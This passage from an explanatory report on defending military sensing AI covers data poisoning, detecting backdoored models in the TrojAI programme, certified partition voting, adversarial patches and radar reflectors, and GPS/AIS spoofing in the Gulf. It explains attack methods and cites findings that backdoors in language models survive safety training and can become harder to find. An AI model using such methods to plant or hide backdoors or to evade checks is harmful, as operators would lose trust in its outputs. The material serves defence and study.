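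Clean-label poison gets past filters for a different reason. The altered picture of a fishing boat has pixels similar to those of other fishing boat pictures, so a filter that compares pixels doesn't flag it. A filter that compares a network's internal features might detect that the picture's features resemble those of tankers, but only if that network computes features much as the target model does. The fishing boats with metal reflectors are harder to remove, because the median filter would flag their echoes, but an inspector who then looked at photographs would reasonably return them to the training data.

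A second modality is a better check on false labels. If AIS gives the type "fishing vessel" for a radar echo that measures 200 metres, the label is probably wrong, since even with an 18% error in length the ship would be over 160 metres long. A camera image can confirm the ship's type, but there usually isn't one under cloud or at night. The second source has to be independent of the first, so a radar classifier trained on AIS labels can't be used to check them.

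This check flags more correct labels when the second source errs more often. Suppose 50 of 5,000 radar images carry planted false labels, and a camera model trained on independent labels gets the ship type right 90% of the time. It will contradict about 45 of the false labels, but also about 495 of the 4,950 true ones, so only about one in twelve flagged images has a false label. Sending the 540 flagged images to human reviewers is far less work than reviewing all 5,000. Deleting them automatically would discard 495 good images, many of them probably of unusual ships that are most useful for training.

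### Inspecting a finished model: the TrojAI programme

An armed force that downloads or buys a finished model often can't screen its training data. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting a backdoor (a "trojan" in the programme's vocabulary) by examining the model alone. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how it worked.

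NIST trained sets of models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor, and divided each set into three parts. It released the first so that research teams could build detectors, and withheld the other two so that nobody could identify the backdoored models by hand. Teams sent NIST each detector as a sealed program, which NIST ran on the withheld models inside virtual machines with no network connection. Over 24 rounds, the tasks expanded from image classification to include object detection, text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), malware detection and large language models. In later rounds NIST released far fewer example models, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned, because a real buyer seldom has hundreds to compare.

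ROC-AUC became the main score. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Two methods dominated. One, weight analysis, compares statistics computed from a model's parameters with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast and needs no test images, but it works less well on large networks. A network with far more parameters than its task requires, such as a large standard network that sorts ships into three classes, can hold a backdoor that barely affects the rest of the network.

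The other method is trigger inversion. For each class, a program searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to that one. A clean model should require a fairly large change. If a tiny patch makes the model label every ship a fishing vessel, somebody may have planted it. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models, though it takes much more computation.

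It can also produce a picture of the trigger, which would help an armed force know what to look for on enemy hulls. In a 2024 competition, researchers from the programme recovered triggers from an image model with 16 planted backdoors, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each from eight options. Of the participants, 92% correctly identified a clownfish patch, but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture laid over the whole image, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had designed their tool for patches, but most other entrants also did badly on textures.

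Four teams achieved a perfect detection score of 1.0 in the April 2024 round on language models. However, NIST made all its poisoned language models by fine-tuning public ones, and Reese and colleagues say that a common source model makes detection significantly easier, since a detector can look for odd behaviour in the differences. NIST had also admitted only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Detecting unreliable triggers still matters, because an adversary with 20 ships may be content with a backdoor that hides ten of them.

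Detectors also overfitted to the rounds they were built for. Evaluators took detectors from three early rounds on image models and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. Several did well on models from their own round and poorly on the others, although one team's detectors transferred better with each round. Later analysis found that many detectors still worked when the network design changed but were extremely sensitive to factors such as the learning rate used in training.

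False alarms were also a persistent problem. A clean model can learn shortcuts from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag such a shortcut as a planted trigger. In a sense the alarm is correct, because an adversary who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. For example, if a radar model learned to associate one type of pier with cargo ships, an adversary could exploit that association even though nobody planted it.

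The programme covered image, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tasks, but no language models above about seven billion parameters. Its scores are therefore only indirect evidence about a model that fuses radar and camera data. They do suggest that a clean result from a detector should reduce suspicion of a backdoor but not eliminate it.

### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

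A defender can also accept that some poisoned data will get through and limit how much harm it can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents the clearest method, which comes with a mathematical guarantee and has three steps.

1. Split the training set into $k$ parts that share no examples. A simple function of each example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, decides which part it joins.
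2. Train one model on each part, separately.
3. Show a new image to all $k$ models and take the answer with the most votes.

An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding poisoned examples can't move clean ones to different parts. Each planted example enters only one part, so it affects one model and can change at most one vote.

Suppose there are 50 models, and 34 label an echo "hostile" while 16 label it "benign". Each poisoned example can at worst turn one "hostile" vote into a "benign" one, which narrows the gap by two. After eight such changes the vote is 26 to 24 and the answer is still "hostile". A ninth makes it 25 to 25. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe against

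$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down and $t$ is 1 if the rule for ties favours the runner-up and 0 if it doesn't. Here that gives eight or nine, so eight is safe under either rule. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes an example from one part and may add one to another. The defender can therefore be sure of surviving only four altered images.

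The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like and however much the attacker knows. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not work on a model trained without poisoned data. It does not cover a trigger that exploits a natural shortcut. It also guarantees only that poison won't change the model's answer, not that the answer is correct.

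This defence lowers accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three public image sets. The last column gives the number of training-data insertions or deletions that the classifications of at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

| Training set | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
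| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small colour photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more for photographs, and radar images of ships are probably closer to photographs. When the photograph set is divided among 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 pictures and gets 23% of answers right. Their combined vote is right less than half the time, so fewer than half the images can withstand even the smallest amount of poisoning.

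Nine changes in 50,000 images is very few. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in their language models' training data, and a fleet that broadcasts a false type for a year could easily cause that many radar images to be mislabeled. The guarantee can never exceed $k/2$, so protection against 250 insertions requires at least 500 models, nearly all in agreement. With a radar set of 5,000 images, each model would train on only ten. With 50 models, 250 planted images would average five per part, and almost every part would contain at least one. The vote might still hold, since five images may not be enough to change a model's answer, but the guarantee would not cover that many insertions.

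Later work has improved the method, but the overall situation is the same. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern that gives a stronger guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its central conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. In that case, a defender who wants a much larger guarantee would need models that learn from fewer examples, because a better voting scheme would not be enough.

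The defence works better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then first learn general features from all the images without labels, and use only the labels in its own part. On the colour photographs, with 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi found that this kept accuracy at 89% and that predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 false labels. False ship types on AIS nearly fit this assumption because the ships and their echoes are real, but a fleet can also choose where to sail and so which echoes enter the training set.

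### Repair after discovery

When a defender discovers poisoned data, the safest repair is to delete it and train a new model from scratch. This requires a complete list of the bad examples, which the provenance ledger helps to compile, and it can take a lot of computation. Partition training reduces the computation because only the models whose parts contained bad examples have to be retrained. For the colour photographs split into 50 parts, retraining took about a minute and a half per model on one graphics processor.

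Restoring an earlier clean version is faster, if someone kept both the data and the model, but choosing the date is difficult. If a group of tankers has broadcast a false type for a year, the last clean version is a year old and was not trained on equipment the adversary has introduced since. Engineers would have to restore that version and then retrain it on the past year's data with the false labels removed.

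A user who received only a finished model can do neither, and has to alter the model itself. The user can prune the internal units that respond to the trigger, or use selective amnesia, a method from TrojAI. In selective amnesia, engineers train the model on clean images with random labels until this erases both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task. They then retrain it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled images.

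TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

$S$ is the attack's success rate and $A$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 96% to 90% scores 0.84. One method for image models scored 0.97 and left the trigger working about 7% of the time. It compares the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images and corrects suspicious differences. In a separate test, attack success rose from about 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different domain.

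The best score for language models was 0.52, but this overstates how well the repairs worked because clean models count as complete backdoor removals and raise the average. In the poisoned models, the winning entry left the trigger working about 66% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. Hershkovitz likewise calls pruning and unlearning (removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model) immature and costly.

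Further training on good behaviour does not reliably remove backdoors either. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that Reese and colleagues summarise, backdoors in language models survived several kinds of safety training. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made that behaviour harder to find. A defender who knows the trigger can at least measure the attack success rate after a repair to see how much of the backdoor remains.

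### What the official guidance asks for

The NSA document of May 2025 is the broadest official statement on these defences from the United States and its allies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the document, and its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Following it is voluntary.

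Besides hashes, signatures and the ledger, NSA and its partners ask users of outside data and models to consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier that the product contains no known compromised data. Such a certificate doesn't cover poisoning that the supplier hasn't detected. For sites such as Wikipedia, they recommend taking copies in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. For data gathered from the open web, they suggest checking for consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An adversary would then have to control many sites, as the Pravda network already does. They say an organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

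The agencies want engineers to screen and clean data before every training run, including small updates. They also recommend combining several distinct models, which follows the same reasoning as partition voting but lacks its guarantee.

Two recommendations look weaker than the rest. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This works on the radar threshold, but later results from Souly and colleagues make it doubtful for backdoors. The second is a rule of thumb that a slow decline suggests ordinary drift (the gradual change in incoming data as the world changes), while an abrupt change suggests an attack. Under this rule, gradual poisoning of field data would pass as drift.

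Later official documents address the same problem more generally. According to ExecutiveGov, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "secure-by-design" AI in national security and for agencies to share information about threats to it. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to attack models before deployment, and combine checks on data and provenance with input filters and monitoring during use. Hershkovitz advises operators of such systems to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to decide beforehand how they will work when they no longer trust a model's output.

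## Deceiving the model behind a single sensor

Even a model trained on clean data is open to evasion, in which an adversary alters the image, scene or recording that the model receives. Evasion is easy when the attacker can edit every pixel of a digital image, but much harder when a physical object has to deceive a sensor from a distance.

### Choosing the change

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the error. Evasion holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

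$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each change too small to notice.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate $g_i$ at which the loss rises as pixel value $i$ increases. For small changes,

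$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The fast gradient sign method makes the sum as large as possible by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, every $g_i$ has size 0.05, and the attacker changes each value by 0.02, which is hard to see. The loss rises by 0.02 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 3.1. Under the usual loss for classifiers (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), this would cut a model's confidence in "ship" from 90% to about 4%. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the loss by only about 0.06, because the effects of most of the changes cancel out. The approximation is less accurate for larger changes, so stronger attacks take many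 small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An adversary without a copy of the model can train a substitute and use its gradient instead. If the two gradients have the same sign for a share $s$ of the pixel values, and all gradient entries have equal size as above, the attack keeps a fraction $2s-1$ of its strength. With 60% agreement, the loss in the example still rises by about 0.6, which cuts confidence from 90% to 49%, so even a fairly poor substitute can be useful. The signs are likely to agree for more than half of the pixel values when two models learn the same task from similar pictures, because both probably rely on similar edges and textures.

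In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, measured how much less effective an adversary is when it knows less. They used a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy.

| What the adversary knows | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
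|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the model was nearly useless in every case. Keeping the model completely secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the reason is that the photographs were so uniform that any substitute model would resemble the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an adversary with a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack was 20% instead of 18%.

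In other studies, attacks transfer less reliably between models. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, note that printed patterns that hide people from the popular detector YOLOv2 do not work well on its successor, YOLOv3. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, tried simulated radar attacks on five models. An attack developed on one model fooled another 76.9% of the time, more often than it fooled the original, but attacks developed on the other four usually became less effective when transferred. Keeping a model secret may therefore not stop an attack, though an adversary who can't query the model has no way to know beforehand whether the attack will transfer.

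### Stored pixels and physical objects

The attack in the table changed every pixel of a stored image. To do this to a reconnaissance system, an adversary first has to break into the network that carries or stores its images. An intruder with that access could also delete images or shut the system down. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025 survey) concludes that, given such access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats strong cyber defence as the first line against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. However, an intruder who alters images subtly may go unnoticed for longer than one who deletes them.

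An attacker outside the network has to change something the sensor will observe, usually by adding a printed or painted pattern called a patch. The attacker designs the patch on a computer, but it must still work after printing, in sunlight, and from whatever angle and distance the camera views it. Attackers therefore test each candidate pattern on many simulated views and keep the one that works best on average. They also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt colour changes that a camera would blur. Each requirement leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so a physical attack is usually weaker than a digital one.

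### Patches seen from the air

Zhang and colleagues tested this by driving a Jeep around a remote property with patches on it or on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They ran three detectors on the video and designed the patches with full knowledge of all three. When they added patches to stored images, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches interfered with detection only up to about 100 feet, above which the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the example images show detectors splitting the Jeep into two objects, which an analyst would still notice.

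Two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes, none had a "Jeep" class, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The researchers therefore scored the detectors on whether they located the vehicle, whatever label they gave it. They estimate that hiding an object from a detector at realistic distances would take patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move.

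Du and colleagues got a patch to work from higher up. They printed patterns about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, put them on the roofs of real cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. They measured the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. On the street, a roof patch cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of the score without one. In the car park, it cut the score to 21% for a blue car in shade, 51% for a grey car in sun and 75% for a white car in sun. These conditions favoured the attackers, who had full knowledge of the detector and had optimised the patches on photographs of the same street and car park.

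The two experiments conflict less than their altitudes suggest, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels cover it. A 1.2-metre patch is 60 pixels wide if each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, but only four pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. To be 60 pixels wide in the satellite image, the patch would have to measure 18 metres across, which is much smaller than a football field but far too large for a car. RAND's 100-foot limit is therefore specific to its camera and patches, but its broader point about size holds for vehicles seen from space.

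*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds less field evidence than its title suggests. Its outdoor results have the same frame counts and scores as the 2021 experiment, which Woo and Lee credit in their table. Their digital results are new. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects, placing boxes accurately and avoiding false alarms. An optimised roof patch cut the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 6.0, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20.0, so just covering the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. Their objectness scores, which fell 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one, support this better.

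In digital tests by both teams, strips around the car lowered objectness more than a patch on its roof. Outdoors, the strips did worse than the patch, probably because small errors in placement or viewing angle changed their position relative to the car. A defender who ranks threats by digital tests alone could prepare for the wrong one. Researchers are also trying to make effective patches smaller. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 design that balances effectiveness against area.

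### Reflectors in radar images

To deceive radar, an adversary has to change an object's echo rather than its paint. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, sends a radar pulse back towards its source. One a foot wide can look as bright as a target with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

Zhang and colleagues set radar images of ten types of military vehicle in larger landscapes, trained a detector on the resulting images, and added simulated reflectors to them.

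| Test condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The researchers consider reflectors a poor way to hide something, because the defender can retrain the model to recognise vehicles despite them and the bright spots may prompt someone to send a camera. The test did not show whether retraining would also work against larger reflectors or reflectors in other positions. The researchers had difficulty optimising the positions of several reflectors, so they tried every location on a few images instead.

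Lemeire and colleagues took that problem further by searching for reflector positions and orientations that would work from all sides, without assuming that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. With four simulated reflectors about a foot wide, the model misidentified a vehicle 69.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 7.4% when the reflectors were placed randomly but still faced all four quarters, so the attack depended on more than bright spots. With well-placed reflectors, the rate was 40.7% for three and 82.2% for eight.

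This weakens any claim that reflectors achieve little against a recognition model, but it provides less evidence about whether they can hide a vehicle. The test images were small crops with one vehicle near the centre, so the model only had to identify the vehicle. A tank misclassified as a truck still appears on the map. The attacker also had to know the radar's technical specifications, and the researchers had to guess the strength of the radar pulse because the 1990s images have no absolute scale. They write that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system and that every evaluation in the field is a simulation.

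*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) also describes a digital attack, which darkens part of a ship's echo in a calculated pattern to mislead ship detectors. Detection fell from about 97 to 37 on a lenient version of the mAP score, and the share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%. False alarms also rose, from 0.04 to about one per image, which could draw attention to a fleet trying to hide. To produce the effect physically, an adversary would have to send jamming signals that combine with the real echoes in just the right way, which the paper suggests as a possibility but doesn't test. RAND points out that an adversary able to place signals so precisely in a radar image could also fool the human analyst, and would have little reason to fool only the model. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which warps radar images slightly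 to cause errors, still calls the design of attacks that are both effective and suited to radar an open problem.

### Voices in intercepted calls

For signals intelligence, Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds static too faint for a listener to notice. The attack made transcription software render a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". They then compared the attack with three crude changes, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

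| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times per second the sound is measured. Lowering it by 10% significantly reduced accuracy, though a listener would not notice the change. The defender can train on recordings with many sampling rates, or reduce every recording to the lowest common rate.

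The comparison is unfair to the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software and RAND used it against speaker identification. The comparison shows that crude changes can beat a misapplied adversarial attack, but not whether they would beat one built for the task. But RAND also gave the attack an advantage by inserting it digitally. When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, static spoiled the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips.

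RAND considers speech the area where adversarial attacks may be closest to practical use. It cites FAKEBOB, a 2021 method that needs only query access to a model. FAKEBOB succeeded in 70–100% of tests in which a loudspeaker played the adversarial recording to a microphone, but those tests took place in quiet rooms with the equipment close together. RAND also left out radar and other non-voice emissions, so its results don't cover all of signals intelligence.

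### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argues that a clever program could accurately track a moving vehicle from the few frames in which it is detected, even if a patch hid it in 99% of video frames, a far higher success rate than RAND's patches achieved outdoors. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average.

This assumes, as an endnote states, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Without that assumption, errors would still average 1% of frames, but their spacing would change. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 46 centimetres between frames, so the angle, the light and the patch look almost the same in both. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

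A simple way to allow for this is to assume that each result, "found" or "missed", lasts for a fixed time before conditions change enough to produce a new one. In every row below, the detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames in the long run.

| How long each result lasts | Average time between new chances that succeed | Chance of no detection in a given minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
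| One second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| Ten seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |

Du and colleagues' results make long runs of misses plausible. The strength of their attack varied with the car and the lighting, which change slowly or not at all during a flight. At the extreme, a patch might hide 99 cars in every frame and never hide the hundredth. The success rate would still be 99%, but continued filming would never reveal the 99 hidden cars.

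Correlation between frames also helps the defender. A tracker that accepted every isolated detection would follow many false alarms, so it may require two in a row. If frames were independent, a vehicle detected in 1% of them would pass that test only about once every five and a half minutes. If each result instead lasts a second, the detector finds the vehicle in 30 consecutive frames whenever it finds it at all, which is much better evidence. A drone operator would probably gain most by changing the viewing angle or height, since more frames of the same view add little. RAND's argument does not apply to a satellite that takes one photograph per pass.

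### How far RAND's conclusion holds

RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, mainly because such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target model and are hard to deliver in the field. It adds that simpler techniques are often cheaper and more effective.

There is good evidence that these attacks are hard to deliver, at least against vehicles seen from far away. The argument that an attacker needs to know the model is weaker, because in RAND's toy test an adversary who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. The radar work of 2025 and 2026 shows that better optimisation makes simulated attacks stronger, but it does not test whether anyone could deliver them. It therefore gives reason to doubt RAND's low estimate of what reflectors can do, but does not answer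 its main objection that attacks are hard to deliver. The 2025 survey also says that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it appears to cite RAND for this, so it is not independent support.

RAND's conclusion is also limited in scope. Zhang and colleagues tested only a few combinations of model and attack, and they did not assess attacks delivered through a computer network. They also did not study decoys, which an adversary can use to overwhelm analysts with false positives. This omission is important because an adversary may find it easier to add a false object than to hide a real one. However, the researchers note that decoys give the defender examples for retraining, whereas a successful attempt to hide something leaves no sign that anything is wrong.

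### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct response to gradient attacks. At each step, the training program looks for the most damaging change to an image within chosen limits, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender prepares for. If the program takes ten gradient steps to find each damaging change, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. The model may also lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because it can no longer rely on cues that are informative but easy to alter.

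The protection is reliable only for changes like those in $\Delta$. Training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare a model for a bright patch on a roof. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training with patches in places where an adversary could put them. RAND's retraining against reflectors was a simple version of this, with one kind of reflector in one position. The retraining restored 24 of the 25 lost points, but RAND doesn't report how the retrained detector performed on scenes without reflectors.

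RAND also recommends analysing each image at several scales. A patch that works when a car is 100 pixels long may fail when the software shrinks the car to 50 or 25, so the defender would run a suitable model at each size and compare the results. Adding half-size and quarter-size copies increases the number of pixels by only 31%, but doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number. The defender may also have to train and maintain several models. If a detection at any scale counts, false alarms accumulate. With a false alarm in 2% of images at each of three scales, nearly 6% of images could have at least one. Shrinking can also erase a small target, and enlarging can't recover detail that the camera missed.

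RAND argues for this defence but has not tested it. Its Jeep experiment gives some indirect support, because all the patches failed at greater heights, including one designed to tolerate changes in size. An adversary who knew which scales the defender used could optimise a single pattern for all of them, though it would probably be weaker at each.

Two other defences did badly in RAND's toy test. The first split the training data among several models and kept some models as spares, so that the defender could replace one whose parameters an adversary had stolen. With three models, each was only 10–12% accurate under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence scrambled the pixels in a way the adversary would struggle to copy. This weakened the attacks but lowered the model's accuracy when not under attack by 20%, because image networks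 depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

A defender can also look for signs of the attack. Woo and Lee suggest searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns and checking whether detections flicker unnaturally between video frames. They cite a 2025 benchmark showing that how well a defence locates patches does not reliably predict how well it restores detection, so buyers should ask for a measure of restored detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that making the model robust is worthwhile only in some settings, and that the design of the surrounding system can often manage the risk. If a drone can circle a suspicious vehicle, a second pass from another angle may cost less than retraining the model. A satellite may not return for hours, so its operator has more reason to pay for a robust model.

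## False signals, fabricated images and planted reports

Retraining a model on patches and reflectors helps against inputs that the model misinterprets, but not against spoofing, which works even when the model interprets its input correctly. An adversary can spoof the input without a copy of the model or any knowledge of how it works.

### What a navigation receiver can check

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal, and the receiver converts the delay into a distance. For satellite $i$, the measured distance is

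$$\rho_i = |p - s_i| + c\,b,$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs four satellites. A fifth allows a check. If one signal is wrong, no single position fits all five distances.

An adversary can defeat this check by transmitting a complete set of false signals calculated for some other place $p'$. The distances then fit $p'$, and the receiver detects no error because the check tests only whether the signals agree with one another. The civilian GPS signal that most ships rely on has a public format and carries no digital signature. Encryption stops an adversary from composing military signals, but not from rebroadcasting a recording of them or jamming them with noise. Better receivers look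 for a sudden jump in signal strength, or use several antennas to check that the signals come from different parts of the sky.

The same receiver often supplies position and time to many other systems, so one false signal can cause errors in systems that seem unrelated to navigation. A drone whose receiver places it two kilometres too far north will report every vehicle it films about two kilometres too far north. If two listening stations locate a radio by comparing when its signal reaches each of them, a clock error of one microsecond at one station shifts the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres. If a ship is moving at 15 knots and the times in its reports are off by a minute, software that matches the reports to a radar image will look for the ship more than 460 metres from where it was.

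### What an AIS receiver can check

An AIS transponder broadcasts the position it gets from the ship's navigation receiver, so a false navigation signal can make it broadcast a false position. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that coastal receivers pick up these false positions and other ships then see them on their charts. Someone far outside the false signal's range can therefore get a false picture from equipment that is working correctly.

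An AIS receiver checks each message for transmission errors. Software can also check the seven-digit registration number that the International Maritime Organization assigns to a ship. The first six digits are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn, and the sum of the results should end in the seventh digit. The bulk carrier *Al Watan*, listed in *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* by the ship-tracking software company Windward, has the number 9615030. Its sum is 130, which ends in 0 and so matches the seventh digit.

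This catches most typing errors but not lies, because every number ever issued passes it. According to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026), some tankers in the Gulf have broadcast the numbers of ships that were scrapped years ago. Crews also type some fields by hand. During the war with Iran, one bulk carrier broadcast "CHINA OWNER&CREW" as it passed through the strait. Windward lists the ship as Chinese-owned, but any crew could have typed the same words.

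Software can also reject positions that make no physical sense, such as a tanker on a runway or a jump that would require a speed of 300 knots. This check does not catch a slow drift, because each step is plausible. A reported position that drifts from the true one at one knot will be off by 18.5 kilometres after ten hours.

### The Gulf in 2025 and 2026

During the fighting of June 2025, Windward counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by interference in the Gulf between 15 and 18 June. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS jamming disrupts navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the number later reached about 1,600, and that at the peak nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region had trouble at least once in 24 hours.

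It began again when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a day, about 1,100 ships appeared in false positions, some of them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. By 7 March the count had passed 1,650, in at least 30 clusters from Kuwait to Muscat. The false tracks mostly formed circles in the first week, and later became zigzags that moved a ship's apparent position between several places in a day. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

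AIS interference can make a nearly empty port look busy, as it did at Fujairah. Ships had left the anchorage after attacks on the port's fuel tanks, and Windward describes a near-absence of vessels there. Yet its map for 8 March shows a dense cluster of ships, because interference had falsely placed vessels from elsewhere at the port. A model that estimated port activity by counting AIS positions would have reported a busy port even though its count was correct.

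Vessels that were not transmitting AIS made traffic look lighter than it was. Fortune reports that Windward's software identified 296 vessels off Bandar Abbas on 21 April, only 74 of which were transmitting AIS. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) names missile and drone attacks, rather than the interference, as the main reason for the collapse in traffic.

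### Telling jamming, spoofing and faults apart

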